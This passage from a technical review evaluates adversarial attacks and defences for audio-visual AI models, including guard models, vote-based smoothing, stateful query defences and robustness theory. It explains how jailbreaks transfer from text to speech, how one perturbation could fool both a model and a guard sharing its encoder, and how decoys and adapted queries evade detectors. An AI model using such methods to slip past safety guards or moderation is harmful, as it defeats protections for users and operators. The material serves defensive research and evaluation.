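| Audio encoder's output | 89.1% | −1.77 dB |
| Attention to the picture (lowered) | 18.7% | −1.02 dB |
| Attention to the sound (raised) | 56.2% | 0.33 dB |
| Attention in general (randomised) | 17.2% | 0.05 dB |
| Internal states | 15.1% | 0.56 dB |
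| All six together | 96.0% | −6.23 dB |

When the attack combined all six objectives, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 3.9%. Random guessing would score higher on any multiple-choice test with 25 or fewer options, so the added sound did more than reduce the model to guessing. The model was also nearly as confident in its wrong answers (0.85) as in its answers to clean clips (0.93), so a detector that flags low confidence would miss most of the wrong answers.

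These attacks are loud. A negative figure in the last column means that the added sound carries more energy than the original, about four times as much for the combined attack. The limits on how much each sample can change range from 0.3 to 1.0, on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1, while AudioPure's tests mostly used a limit of 0.002. A listener would surely notice bells about as loud as the soundtrack, although Hussain and colleagues describe some of the attacks as having low perceptual distortion, based partly on an image-similarity measure applied to spectrograms.

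The loudest attack in the table did the least damage, however, so loudness doesn't explain the results. Attention may explain them better. Under the combined attack, the model's average attention score for the sound rose from 9.0 to 29.2, while its score for the picture fell only from 15.5 to 13.3. The model still used the picture, but the sound outweighed it. Similarly, an attacked soundtrack overrode a clean picture in Tian and Xu's smaller models.

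The bell sound was less effective on questions about musical performances, where it succeeded 13.8% of the time. A version optimised on those performances succeeded on 89.1% of questions about them but only 2.3% of questions in AVQA. Attacks on two newer models, Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni, succeeded on about 5% and 4% of questions, even with full access to the models.

Those last figures come from the first objective in the table, which reached only 10.3% on VideoLLaMA2 in the same test, but 93.2% when it was run for 500,000 steps with more clips. The low figures for the Qwen models, and the equally low ones for transfer between models, may therefore only reflect optimisation that stopped too early, and are not good evidence that the newer models are robust. Hussain and colleagues tested no defences, but recommend checking whether the sound and the picture match.

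### A vote over ten replies

Su, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SmoothGuard*, adapt the idea behind randomised smoothing to models that write sentences. Two replies rarely match word for word, so the defence can't simply count votes. It works as follows:

1. Make nine copies of the image or recording with fresh Gaussian noise, and keep the original as a tenth. The text stays as it is, because changing it made the model much worse.
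2. Have the model reply to all ten.
3. Turn each reply into an embedding with RoBERTa, a small language model, and split the ten embeddings into two clusters.
4. Take the larger cluster and return the reply closest to its centre.

The method needs no retraining, but it takes about ten times as much computation. Nobody has proved how large a perturbation the clustering can withstand, so the method has no robustness certificate.

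Su and colleagues present this as a unified defence for images and audio, but all their experiments use images, and they leave audio to future work. Their settings would not carry over easily to audio. They recommend noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.2. In a waveform that runs from −1 to 1, noise of 0.1 is as strong as speech with a root-mean-square level of 0.1. The audio certificates of Park and colleagues used noise of at most 0.02.

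The safety tests used harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench, a benchmark of text–image pairs, but replaced its pictures with one adversarial image prepared in advance for the model. A separate classifier, LlamaGuard-7B, labelled each reply as safe or unsafe. Averaged over seven categories of harm, the attack success rate fell from 41.4% to 23.5% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 3.5% to 1.8% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On ordinary questions, Qwen's accuracy rose slightly and LLaVA's fell slightly.

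Nearly halving the rate is useful, but the defence is compared only with the same model undefended. The results also don't include a run with an ordinary picture, so part of the 41.4% may come from requests that LLaVA would answer without any attack. On Qwen, the attack hardly worked in the first place.

Su and colleagues also do not report an adaptive attack, although the vote is a clear target for one. Suppose each noisy copy independently produces a harmful reply with probability p, the original always does, and the clustering separates harmful replies from safe ones perfectly. A harmful reply then wins if at least five of the nine noisy copies produce one, which happens about 10% of the time if p is 30% and about 90% of the time if p is 70%. The vote therefore suppresses attacks that usually fail under noise and strengthens those that usually survive it. An attacker can try to raise p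 by averaging over the noise during optimisation, as expectation over transformation (EOT) does.

Su and colleagues describe feedback that refines the noise and clustering over time, which would make SmoothGuard an adaptive defence, but the procedure they specify and test doesn't include this feedback.

A newer comparison suggests that much of the benefit comes simply from disturbing the image. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that random image transformations, which it calls a black-box defence, raised ordinary models from near zero under attack to about the level of models with robust encoders. Against strong attacks, it favours building an adversarially trained image encoder into the model from the start, which gave 11.7% better accuracy on visual questions than more constrained plug-in encoders. This work, too, covers only images.

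### A separate model as guard

Another approach leaves the input alone and has a second model decide whether to let it through. In *OMNIGUARD*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained such a guard for text, images, video and audio, alone or in combination. It labels the input safe or unsafe, names the rules the input breaks, and writes an explanation.

Zhu and colleagues collected more than 210,000 labelled examples, gave larger models the correct label for each one, and had them write an explanation justifying it. The researchers then trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni to produce the label, the categories and the explanation together.

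They tested the guard on 15 benchmarks. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of unsafe inputs that a guard catches with the share of inputs it flags that are in fact unsafe.

| Input | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B before training | Best other model | OmniGuard-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text (average of five benchmarks) | 66.6 | 77.1 (Qwen3-235B) | 77.2 |
| Images (average of three) | 56.3 | 75.2 (Qwen3-VL-235B) | 74.9 |
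| Video, SafeWatch-Bench | 68.6 | 84.2 (GPT-4o) | 90.9 |
| Video, SafeSora | 64.3 | 68.0 (Qwen2.5-VL-72B) | 71.8 |
| Recorded speech, MuTox | 30.8 | 38.7 (GPT-4o) | 43.7 |
| Synthetic speech, WildGuardMix-TTS | 78.8 | 81.6 (GPT-4o) | 87.8 |

A fairly small model thus matches or beats much larger ones, and one design handles every input type. F1 matters here because accuracy alone can fail to show that a guard is useless. LLaMA Guard 3 Vision classified every image as safe, which gave it 64.2% accuracy but an F1 of zero.

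The results are weakest for audio. The high score is for written prompts read aloud by a speech synthesiser, and the training data included 10,000 clips made in the same way. On recorded speech, the F1 score was half as high. The image scores are also uncertain, because Zhu and colleagues list exactly the same number of training and test images for all three collections. That may be a clerical error, but if the training and test images overlap, the scores are too high.

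For inputs that combine text with an image, a video or a recording, they report only accuracy, which is what they do for benchmarks that contain only unsafe examples. Like DoPa's detection rates, these scores don't measure how often the guard would flag harmless inputs.

Training the guard with written explanations, rather than on labels alone, raised its scores by only 1 to 2 points on each single input type. The explanations made more difference on combined inputs. Training with them improved on the untrained model in all three benchmarks, while training on labels alone made the guard worse in two of them. The guard takes longer to reach a verdict when it has to write out its reasoning.

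### Unsafe content and tampered content

OmniGuard checks what an input contains, while WaveGuard and the other detectors described earlier check whether someone has tampered with it. A plainly spoken request for help with a crime contains no perturbation, so a tampering detector should pass it and a content guard should stop it. SoundBreak's bells are the reverse case. The clip shows an ordinary scene, the question is harmless and the answer is only false, so it would be correct for a content guard to pass it.

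A perturbation could also mislead the guard itself. Zhu and colleagues report no tests with perturbed inputs and no adaptive attacks, so OmniGuard's scores apply only to unsafe content without adversarial noise. They built OmniGuard from Qwen2.5-Omni, so it started with the same encoders as any Qwen2.5-Omni model it might protect. A perturbation that misleads the model might therefore also mislead the guard, though they did not test this.

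Sharing an encoder with the model it protects can sometimes help a guard. If an attacker moves a harmless photograph's embedding towards something dangerous, as CrossFire moved photographs towards a tiger, a guard with the same encoder also receives the dangerous embedding and may flag it, whereas a guard with a different encoder may receive a harmless embedding and let the photograph through.

Sharing encoders is a disadvantage when the attacker wants both models to misread the input. If one perturbation makes the shared encoder represent an alarm as music, the model will answer wrongly and the guard will have no conflicting evidence. An attacker who wants to get a forbidden video past moderation can prepare the perturbation on the public Qwen2.5-Omni and hope that it still works after Zhu and colleagues' fine-tuning. Like a panel of speech recognisers, a guard with different encoders would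 help only if such attacks rarely transfer. SoundBreak's weak transfer results don't establish that they rarely do, for the reason given above.

A text guard that reads only the model's finished reply would avoid part of the problem, because it never receives the perturbed pixels or audio samples. SmoothGuard's tests used LlamaGuard to check replies, but only to score the results. Such a guard would still pass a false answer that breaks none of its rules.

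### When safety learned in text covers speech

Developers have far more safety data for text than for speech, so it would help if a model that refuses a written request also refused the spoken version. *The Alignment Curse* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition that guarantees this.

Take a set of requests in writing and the same requests read aloud. Inside the model, each version becomes a point in a shared representation space. Let P_text and P_audio be the distributions of those points, and suppose that the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, is at most δ. The argument has three steps:

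1. From any point in the space, the model has some probability between 0 and 1 of giving an unsafe reply.
2. The average of such a quantity can differ between the two distributions by at most their total variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability that they assign to any one event.
3. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to √(δ/2).

If the model gives unsafe replies to the written requests with probability at most ε, then for the spoken ones

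$$\Pr_{\text{audio}}[\text{unsafe}]\le\varepsilon+\sqrt{\delta/2}$$

With ε = 0.02, the limit grows quickly as the two versions drift apart:

| δ | √(δ/2) | Limit on unsafe replies to speech |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1.00 | None |

Even a δ of 0.02 allows six times as many unsafe replies to speech as to text. When δ is 2 or more, the bound rules nothing out, because no probability exceeds 1.

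The same inequality implies that close alignment can also help attackers. A jailbreak (an attack meant to get past a model's safety training) that works in writing is then likely to work when spoken, which is the "curse" of the title. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Chen and colleagues estimated δ at 0.02 for one group of text jailbreaks. Replies to the written versions had an average harmfulness of 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, and replies to the spoken versions 0.75. The gap of 0.09 is just within the 0.10 that the bound allows. For a second group, with δ at 0.22, the gap was 0.25. On another model, InteractiveOmni, every estimate of δ was above 3, and the first group's average harmfulness fell from 0.83 in writing to 0.35 in speech. Poor alignment made the spoken attacks less effective there, but it would also leave safety training in text with no guaranteed effect on speech.

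The evidence for defence is thinner. Chen and colleagues present the defensive bound as a corollary and leave its verification to future work. Their results for plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, are consistent with the bound. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B seldom gave a harmful answer, with an average harmfulness of 0.02 in text and 0.04 in speech. But it was much less likely to refuse outright in speech, where 20% of replies lacked any standard refusal phrase, compared with 2% in text.

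OmniGuard offers some support from a different task. When Zhu and colleagues left one input type out of the safety training, F1 on the omitted type fell by 1.5 to 3.4 points for text, images and video, but not for audio. Leaving out text made the guard worse at judging synthetic speech, as one would expect if it applies what it learns from written requests to spoken ones.

The estimates of δ may be too low, and a guarantee needs an upper limit on δ. Chen and colleagues compressed the representations to 15 dimensions before comparing them, which can hide differences between two distributions but can't create any. The bound also applies only to the average over a set of requests, whereas an attacker can search for the worst-case recording.

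Older voice assistants, which transcribe speech and pass only the transcript to a language model, are a special case where δ is zero. An attacker can still force a false transcript, as Carlini and Wagner did, but the language model's text safety training then applies to that transcript.

Chen and colleagues warn that, in a model that takes in sound directly, changes to the audio signal may break the alignment on which the bound depends. SoundBreak's most successful single objective targets something very similar, pushing the embedding of an altered clip away from that of the clean version. On VideoLLaMA2, it cut the cosine similarity between the two to 0.50.

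## Testing a combined defence against an informed attacker

Many of the defences described so far combine several checks in the hope that each will catch what the others miss. The arithmetic behind this hope looks very good. If three detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, an attack gets past all three only 0.1% of the time:

$$0.1\times0.1\times0.1=0.001$$

Suppose each of three detectors misses a tenth of the harmful perturbations within the budget. If their misses are independent, all three miss one in a thousand. An attacker who tries harmful perturbations at random needs about a thousand attempts to find one that all three miss, but an attacker with the detectors' gradients can search for one directly. Against the second attacker, the combination is strong only if no such perturbation exists or finding one is very hard, and we can't tell that from miss rates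 measured on ordinary attacks.

False alarms add up even without an attacker. If each detector wrongly flags 5% of clean inputs, again independently, and the system raises an alarm whenever any of them does, the share of clean inputs it flags is

$$1-0.95^3\approx14.3\%$$

Suppose three detectors each flag 5% of clean inputs, and the defence rejects any input that at least one of them flags. The total false-alarm rate would be 5% if the three always made their mistakes on the same inputs, and 15% if they never did. To keep the total at 5% with independent errors, the defender would have to set each detector to flag only 1.7% of clean inputs, and each would then miss more attacks. A fair comparison between one detector and three therefore uses the same total false-alarm rate for both.

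### Three combinations that failed in 2017

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether several weak defences combine into a strong one. Their attacker had full knowledge of the model and the defence. They used Carlini and Wagner's optimisation method, which searches for the smallest change that makes the attack succeed, so they mainly report the size of that change (its ℓ2 length) rather than robust accuracy at a fixed perturbation budget. For each dataset, they drew 100 test images and kept those the classifier labelled correctly.

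The first defence that He and colleagues attacked was an early version of Xu, Evans and Qi's feature squeezing, which compared the model's outputs on the original image and two squeezed versions, one rounded to fewer brightness levels and one smoothed. To get past it, an image must be misclassified and receive nearly the same class probabilities in all three versions. The attack followed gradients through the original and smoothed versions. Rounding gives no useful gradient, so the attack checked the rounded version of each candidate during the search and kept the candidates that passed.

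| Defence | Average change, MNIST | Average change, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Smoothing alone | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Fewer brightness levels alone | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Detector using both | 4.76 | 0.601 |

The attack beat the combined detector on every image. On MNIST it needed a change 23.3% larger than it did against the stronger squeezer alone. He and colleagues call these changes very small, which understates the change on MNIST. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels, a change of 4.76 moves each pixel by 17% of the range from black to white, and a person would notice that. On CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives a change of less than three of the 255 brightness steps per value.

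On CIFAR-10, an image that gets past the combined detector will nearly always have the same wrong label after rounding, so it should also beat rounding alone. Yet the attack on rounding alone needed a larger change (0.945) than the attack on the combined detector (0.601). Most likely, the search against rounding was poor and made that defence look stronger than it is. The 23.3% figure for MNIST also comes from comparing two imperfect searches, so the true gain from combining the squeezers could be larger or smaller.

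The next combination was an ensemble of specialists by Abbasi and Gagné. For MNIST's ten digits, it has one general classifier and up to 20 specialists, each trained on a subset chosen according to which digits attacks tend to confuse. When the classifiers disagree, the ensemble's confidence falls, and it rejects images with low confidence. The attack minimised the summed losses of all the classifiers trained on the target digit. It succeeded on every image, with confidence above the average for clean images. The average change to an image was 3.87, only 6% more than the 3.65 needed to fool a single classifier at similar confidence.

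The last combination joined three CIFAR-10 detectors that different groups had developed separately. One examines the image, another the network's inner layers, and the third its last hidden layer. If a score D above zero means an alarm, the attacker has to satisfy one condition:

$$\max\big(D_1(x+\delta),\,D_2(x+\delta),\,D_3(x+\delta)\big)\le 0$$

The attack required an average change of 0.18 against the network with detectors, compared with 0.11 against the same network without them. This is an increase of about 60%, but a change of 0.18 spread over the whole image is still less than one brightness step per value.

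He and colleagues then tested how independent the detectors were, by making adversarial examples against one and trying them on the other two.

| Examples made against | Fooled the image detector | Fooled the inner-layer detector | Fooled the last-layer detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Last-layer detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

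The image detector caught 49% of the examples made against the inner-layer detector, and the last-layer detector caught 8%, so at least 43% got past all three. The attacker had ignored two of the detectors, yet this success rate is still hundreds of times higher than the 0.1% in the opening calculation.

He et al. advise choosing defences that cover each other's weaknesses. This is sensible, but feature squeezing and the ensemble of specialists were already attempts to do so. The results also don't show that every combination is weak. A system that raises an alarm whenever any part does is at least as hard to evade as its strongest part, so one that includes WaveGuard's Mel inversion would be at least as hard to evade as Mel inversion alone. The same isn't guaranteed for a system that averages scores or takes a vote, because weak parts can outweigh a strong one.

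### Defences that remember earlier queries

A black-box attacker has no access to gradients but can estimate them by sending many slightly different versions of an input and watching how the output changes. Some defences try to detect this by storing a fingerprint of every query and rejecting any new query that is too similar to an earlier one. This query memory makes the defence adaptive, because its response to an input depends on earlier queries. Researchers have built such defences for both images and audio.

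Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, tested the image versions. Two of these, Blacklight and PIHA, each keep one memory for all users, so an attacker gains nothing by opening new accounts. Blacklight's developers had reported that no attack succeeded in an adaptive test, in which the attacker disguised each query with a small random rotation, shift or zoom. When Feng and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10, one of six attacks reached a 33% success rate and the others almost always failed.

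Feng and colleagues then built a better adaptive attack that uses the information an attacker gains from each rejection. By noticing which queries the system rejects, an attacker can learn how different two queries must be to avoid rejection and keep them just far enough apart. The researchers adapted six existing attacks in this way and left the defences running throughout. The table gives attack success rates on 100 CIFAR-10 images.

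| Attack | Standard form, both defences | Adapted, Blacklight alone | Adapted, PIHA alone | Adapted, both defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 0% | 99% | 83% | 81% |
| Square | 0% | 93% | 99% | 95% |
| HSJA | 0% | 82% | 76% | 67% |
| QEBA | 0% | 98% | 95% | 91% |
| SurFree | 0% | 81% | 67% | 63% |
| Boundary | 0% | 98% | 90% | 89% |

Together the two defences stopped every standard attack, but adapted attacks succeeded in 63% to 95% of cases. The pair did little better than the stronger defence alone. The largest improvement was nine percentage points, against HSJA, and against Square the pair did two points worse than Blacklight alone. With 100 images, differences this small may be due to chance. The limits on the attacker were fairly loose. NES and Square could change each colour value by up to 0.05, or nearly 13 brightness steps, while many tests of image defences allow eight.

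The adapted attacks were also cheap. Successful runs of Square against both defences took 205 queries on average. Feng and colleagues put the price of commercial image services at $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, so an average successful run would cost about 20 to 30 cents. HSJA needed the most queries, 3,159, which would cost less than $5.

Feng and colleagues made Blacklight stricter by raising its similarity threshold, but every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. The change also raised the false-alarm rate from 0.2% to 0.9% on about a million ordinary images. At that rate, a service that receives a million legitimate images a day would reject 9,000 of them instead of 2,000.

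### The same idea for sound

In *Towards the Universal Defense for Query-Based Audio Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Sun and colleagues (2023) built a query memory for speech recognition. It fingerprints each recording by its strongest frequencies and when they occur, which a little noise hardly changes. The defence compares each new recording with 75 earlier ones, using a threshold that would flag 0.1% of ordinary recordings.

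They tested two kinds of adaptive attack. In the first, the attacker adds random noise to spoil the fingerprint. Noise strong enough to do this mostly ruined the attack too, and a little noise made attacks on speech recordings easier to detect. In the second, the attacker mixes unrelated recordings, or decoys, with the real queries. The table gives the detection rate.

| Attack | No decoys | 50% decoys | 60% decoys |
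|---|---|---|---|
| CommanderSong | 98.0% | 76.2% | 5.4% |
| Devil's Whisper | 84.7% | 33.5% | 0% |
| Qin and colleagues' masked attack | 84.0% | 84.0% | 3.0% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 82.5% | 80.3% | 0% |

Guo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their defence withstands decoys, partly because the extra queries would make an attack much more expensive. But with 60% decoys, an attacker sends only 2.5 queries in total for each useful one. Devil's Whisper would need about 375 queries instead of about 150.

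The detection rate measures alarms per block of 75 queries, not the share of attackers caught. Carlini and Wagner's attack takes about 1,000 steps, or 13 blocks, and a single alarm might be enough to block the account. The rates without decoys may therefore make the defence look weaker than it is. Even the 3% rate for Qin and colleagues' attack could mean two alarms, because that attack takes about 5,000 steps. The two rates of zero, however, mean that the defence raised no alarms at all.

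A bigger problem is that three of the four attacks are white-box, so the attacker can run the search on a private copy of the recogniser and send only the finished recording to the defended system. Guo and colleagues counted every step of that search as a query, so they measured the detection of queries that a real attacker wouldn't send. Only Devil's Whisper targets commercial services whose internals the attacker can't see, and its detection rate fell to 33.5% when half the queries were decoys.

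Attacks that transfer from another model avoid query memories for the same reason. Feng and colleagues set these attacks aside as a separate problem, but they are a practical problem for speech models. Fang and colleagues' attack never queries its target, so a query memory would have no earlier versions of the input to compare.

A query memory for video could reject a clip whenever either the picture or the sound matched an earlier query, but it would then block people who upload the same footage with different music. If it required both to match, an attacker could evade detection by changing the soundtrack each time while testing small changes to the picture.

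### A current example with two budgets

*Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an adaptive test of a synthetic-speech detector built on the speech recogniser Whisper. The detector combines two techniques. In the first, a small network selects among compressed versions of Whisper's features, of different widths, for each recording. The second is adversarial training that perturbs only frequencies between 4 and 8 kHz, where speech synthesis tends to leave traces.

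The table gives the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fake recordings the detector misses equals the share of genuine ones it flags as fake. The fakes came from commercial speech generators that were not used in training.

| Attack | Budget | Whisper without the two techniques | Complete detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.19% | 0.53% |
| PGD | ℓ∞, 0.002 | 11.42% | 3.81% |
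| Carlini and Wagner | ℓ2, 2.0 | 15.85% | 5.24% |
| Adaptive PGD | ℓ∞, 0.005 | 22.10% | 7.93% |

Cui and colleagues call the last attack adaptive because it puts the whole perturbation below 4 kHz, outside the band used in training. The rise from 3.81% to 7.93% does not isolate the effect of the attacker's knowledge, because the adaptive attack also had a budget 2.5 times as large. They say they used identical budgets, but they mean that both detectors faced the same attack in each row.

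The detector without the two techniques had no specially trained band for an attacker to avoid, yet its error rose by a factor of 1.9, compared with 2.1 for the complete detector. Most of the rise therefore probably comes from the larger budget, although low frequencies may also be easier to attack in both detectors. Running the two PGD attacks at the same budget would show how much of the rise is due to the budget.

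Even at the same budget of 0.005, the adaptive attack, which is limited to low frequencies, should do no more damage than a well-optimised attack on the full range, because an attacker who may change every frequency can still choose to change only the low ones. Cui and colleagues don't state how many steps their test attacks took, and too few would make the detector look more robust than it is, as happened in some tests of AudioPure. They also trained the detector on attacks with a budget of 0.01, so if the scales are the same, both PGD tests used weaker attacks than the training did.

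The equal error rate may also understate the damage, because it is calculated with a threshold that is reset after each attack to balance the two kinds of error. In practice, an operator sets the threshold in advance, so an attack that makes fakes look more genuine could get more than 7.93% of them through.

The comparison within each row is still good evidence that the training helps against these attacks. Under all three, the complete detector had about a third of the error of the one without the two techniques. The comparison does not measure how much an attacker gains by knowing about the defence.

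### What an image-and-audio defence should pass

For a model that takes both picture and sound, a convincing evaluation would include at least the following tests.

| Test | What to report | What the test can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | Accuracy and false alarms, including on noisy or badly synchronised clips | A detector that flags too many ordinary inputs |
| Picture attacked alone, then sound alone | Accuracy for each, next to a model that uses only the clean input | A model that has stopped using one input, or lets an attacked one override the other |
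| Both attacked in one search | Accuracy under the joint attack | A check that works only while one input is clean |
| Gradients through every component | Results for each part alone, then for the whole | A part that adds nothing, or one that only blocks the gradient |
| Several budgets for each input | Accuracy at each budget, with loudness relative to the recording for sound | A defence tuned to one strength of attack |
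| Cost | Time per input, extra models and the attacker's effort | A defence that is too slow to use, or cheap to beat |

The gradient test has to cover detectors and routers as well as the classifier. The attacker can use BPDA against components that round their input and EOT against components that behave randomly. The attack should also target all the components at once, which Du and colleagues did not test.

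An attack on a system that can reject inputs succeeds only if the system gives a wrong answer and raises no alarm. Evaluators should fix the alarm threshold on clean data before any attack, and report the false-alarm rate for the whole system instead of one rate per detector.

A weak attack makes any defence look good, so the evaluation also has to check the attack:

- Accuracy should not rise as the budget grows, as it did with some of the adversarial calibration heads.
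- A joint attack should do at least as much damage as an attack on one input with the same budget for that input, because it can leave the other unchanged.
- With no limit on the change, accuracy should fall to about zero, because the attacker can replace the whole clip with one from another class.

If a result breaks one of these rules, the search has probably failed, and the accuracy says little about the defence.

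The evaluation should also count a clip as a failure if any attack succeeds on it, because an attacker with access to the model can try each attack and keep whichever works. Suppose a model classifies 100 clean clips correctly. One attack succeeds on 40 of them and another on 35, with 20 clips in common. Together they succeed on 55 clips, so robust accuracy is 45%, although the separate tests give 60% and 65%.

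These tests take a lot of computation but are feasible. Four budgets for each input require four attacks on the picture alone, four on the sound alone and 16 on both. On 1,000 clips, with 100 steps per attack and 20 random draws per step, the 24 attacks need 48 million gradient computations. If each takes 10 milliseconds, one graphics card would finish in about five and a half days. Running only four of the joint attacks would halve that time.

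For a large language model that processes video, computing one gradient might take a second. Even the shorter version would then take about 278 days on a single card. Testing 50 clips instead of 1,000 would cut this to two weeks, but the measured accuracy could be off by about 14 percentage points in either direction, which is more than most of the reported improvements of these defences over their closest competitors.

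## Whether a universal defence is possible

Even a defence that passed every test would have faced only the attacks its evaluators thought of. A universal defence would have to hold against every attack on every type of input, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Researchers have proved several results about whether such a defence can exist, but each depends on assumptions that may not hold for photographs or recordings.

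### When resisting one attack invites another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that for some tasks no model can resist both of two particular types of attack. Their example has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature, which usually equals y, and many weak features, which are mostly noise. Each weak feature has a standard deviation of 1 and an average of +η for class +1 or −η for class −1.

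Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.02. Their sum averages 200 for one class and −200 for the other, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign alone gives the right class about 98% of the time. Two attackers try to change the answer:

- The ℓ∞ attacker may change every feature by up to 0.04. Shifting all the weak features by this amount makes them look exactly like those of the other class, but the strong feature hardly moves.
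- The ℓ1 attacker may make changes whose sizes add up to 2. That is enough to flip the strong feature from −1 to +1, but it would move the sum of the weak features by only 2.

An input whose strong feature points to +1 and whose weak features point to −1 could come from class +1 after the ℓ∞ attack or from class −1 after the ℓ1 attack. The two cases look identical, so any answer is wrong in one of them. Every classifier therefore has an error rate of at least 50% averaged over the two attacks, which is no better than guessing. Tramèr and Boneh prove a slightly weaker result for ℓ∞ noise paired with small rotations and shifts.

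The original argument did not cover video, but it also explains why a model that sees a cello and hears a guitar may be unable to tell which input the attacker altered. The argument fails if the budgets are too small to complete the swap, or if a perturbation leaves some trace.

### Training against several attacks

Results on real images are less extreme than on this toy task. Tramèr and Boneh trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ noise and one other type of attack, either ℓ1 noise or a rotation of up to 30 degrees with a shift of up to three pixels. The table gives union accuracy, the share of images the model classifies correctly under both types of attack.

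| Training | ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise | ℓ∞ noise and rotation |
|---|---|---|
| On ℓ∞ noise only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| On the other type only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| On both types | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| On whichever type is worse for each image | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| Best possible without a trade-off | 66.2% | 71.0% |

The last row shows the lower of two accuracies, each from a specialised model tested against the attack it specialises in. A model trained on both types of attack scores only about five points lower.

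An attacker can also combine the types, for instance by using part of the rotation budget and part of the noise budget on the same image. This lowered the accuracy of the best model in the last column from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. An attacker targeting an audio model could combine noise with reverberation, so testing each separately may overstate robustness.

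Training on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 noise together worked less well on MNIST, even though its digits are much simpler. The model learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, which stops small ℓ∞ changes. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can still push a few pixels over the threshold, but gradient attacks don't find these changes because the gradient below the threshold is zero. The model seemed robust during training, but its accuracy fell to about half under attacks that need no gradients.

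*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) cautions that restarting the attacks from several random points might lower Tramèr and Boneh's figures, though the two report 20 restarts for their gradient attacks on CIFAR-10. The paper also introduces a training method, MSD, which tries a step of each noise type at every stage of the attack and keeps the most damaging one.

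Seven years after MSD, *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) still uses it as a baseline for an adaptive defence that routes each image to suitable expert networks. The new defence's union accuracy over the three norms was 3.0 points higher than MSD's on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes (18.2% compared with 15.2%), and 3.9 points higher on ImageNet-100 (39.7% compared with 35.8%).

The results get worse as the range of attacks widens. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced four new image attacks and found that existing defences gave little protection against attacks they had not been trained on. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) tested 16 defended models on nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Every model did worse than random guessing against its worst-case attack. *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (Dai,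 Xiang and colleagues, 2024) put the best worst-case accuracy at 3.3%. These failures are less serious if a person could not recognise the images at the highest strengths either.

Most published robustness scores are measured under a single norm. *RobustBench* (2020) is a public leaderboard of image classifiers, with more than 80 robust models available for download. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from it under several norms. Their average accuracy over all the norms was 12.3 percentage points below their ℓ∞ accuracy, and their accuracy under the worst norm was 23.5 points below it.

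All these results are about images. The nearest evidence for audio is Wu and colleagues' test on spoken digits, where adversarial training lost some accuracy when the attack changed from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 noise. Neither kind of noise represents reverberation or masking.

### The argument from high dimensions

Shafahi and colleagues went further in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018). Their theorem, as *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) explains it, applies to a class of inputs whose probability density stays below a fixed limit, so its examples don't crowd into one part of the space. As the number of input values grows, a random example from the class becomes almost certain either to be misclassified already or to have an adversarial example a short ℓ2 distance away.

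The reason is concentration of measure, the geometric fact that in a space with many dimensions, most points lie close to the edge of any region that contains a fair share of them. Suppose every input were pure Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a classifier got 1% of inputs wrong. The errors are furthest from the other inputs when they all lie behind a flat boundary 2.33 units from the centre. Even then, a change of length 4.65 can move 99% of inputs into the error region. That length stays the same however many values an input has, while the typical length of an input grows with the number of values, so the change becomes a smaller fraction of the input's length.

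| Input | Number of values | Typical length | Change needed, relative to the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second of audio at 16 kHz | 16,000 | 126 | 3.7% |
| Colour image, 224×224×3 | 150,528 | 388 | 1.2% |
| Ten seconds of audio at 16 kHz | 160,000 | 400 | 1.2% |

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) proves more generally that no classifier with a constant error rate, such as 1%, can be robust if its inputs come from a space of this kind.

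Photographs and recordings are nothing like Gaussian noise, however. Pal and colleagues build on this in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023). They prove that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated, which in their paper means that a large share of its examples occupies a tiny volume. (This is a different idea from concentration of measure, despite the shared word.)

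An example is robust to every change up to ε only if it lies at least ε inside the region that the classifier assigns to its class. In high dimensions, almost all of a region's volume is close to its surface. For example, in a 1,000-dimensional ball of radius 1, only about one part in 10⁴⁶ of the volume is more than 0.1 from the surface. A class can therefore be robust only if its examples are concentrated in such a core.

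Photographs probably fill only a minute fraction of the space of possible images, since almost every random arrangement of pixels looks like static. Their density in that fraction would then be enormous. Shafahi and colleagues' theorem is strong only when density has a low upper limit, so it would rule out very little for photographs.

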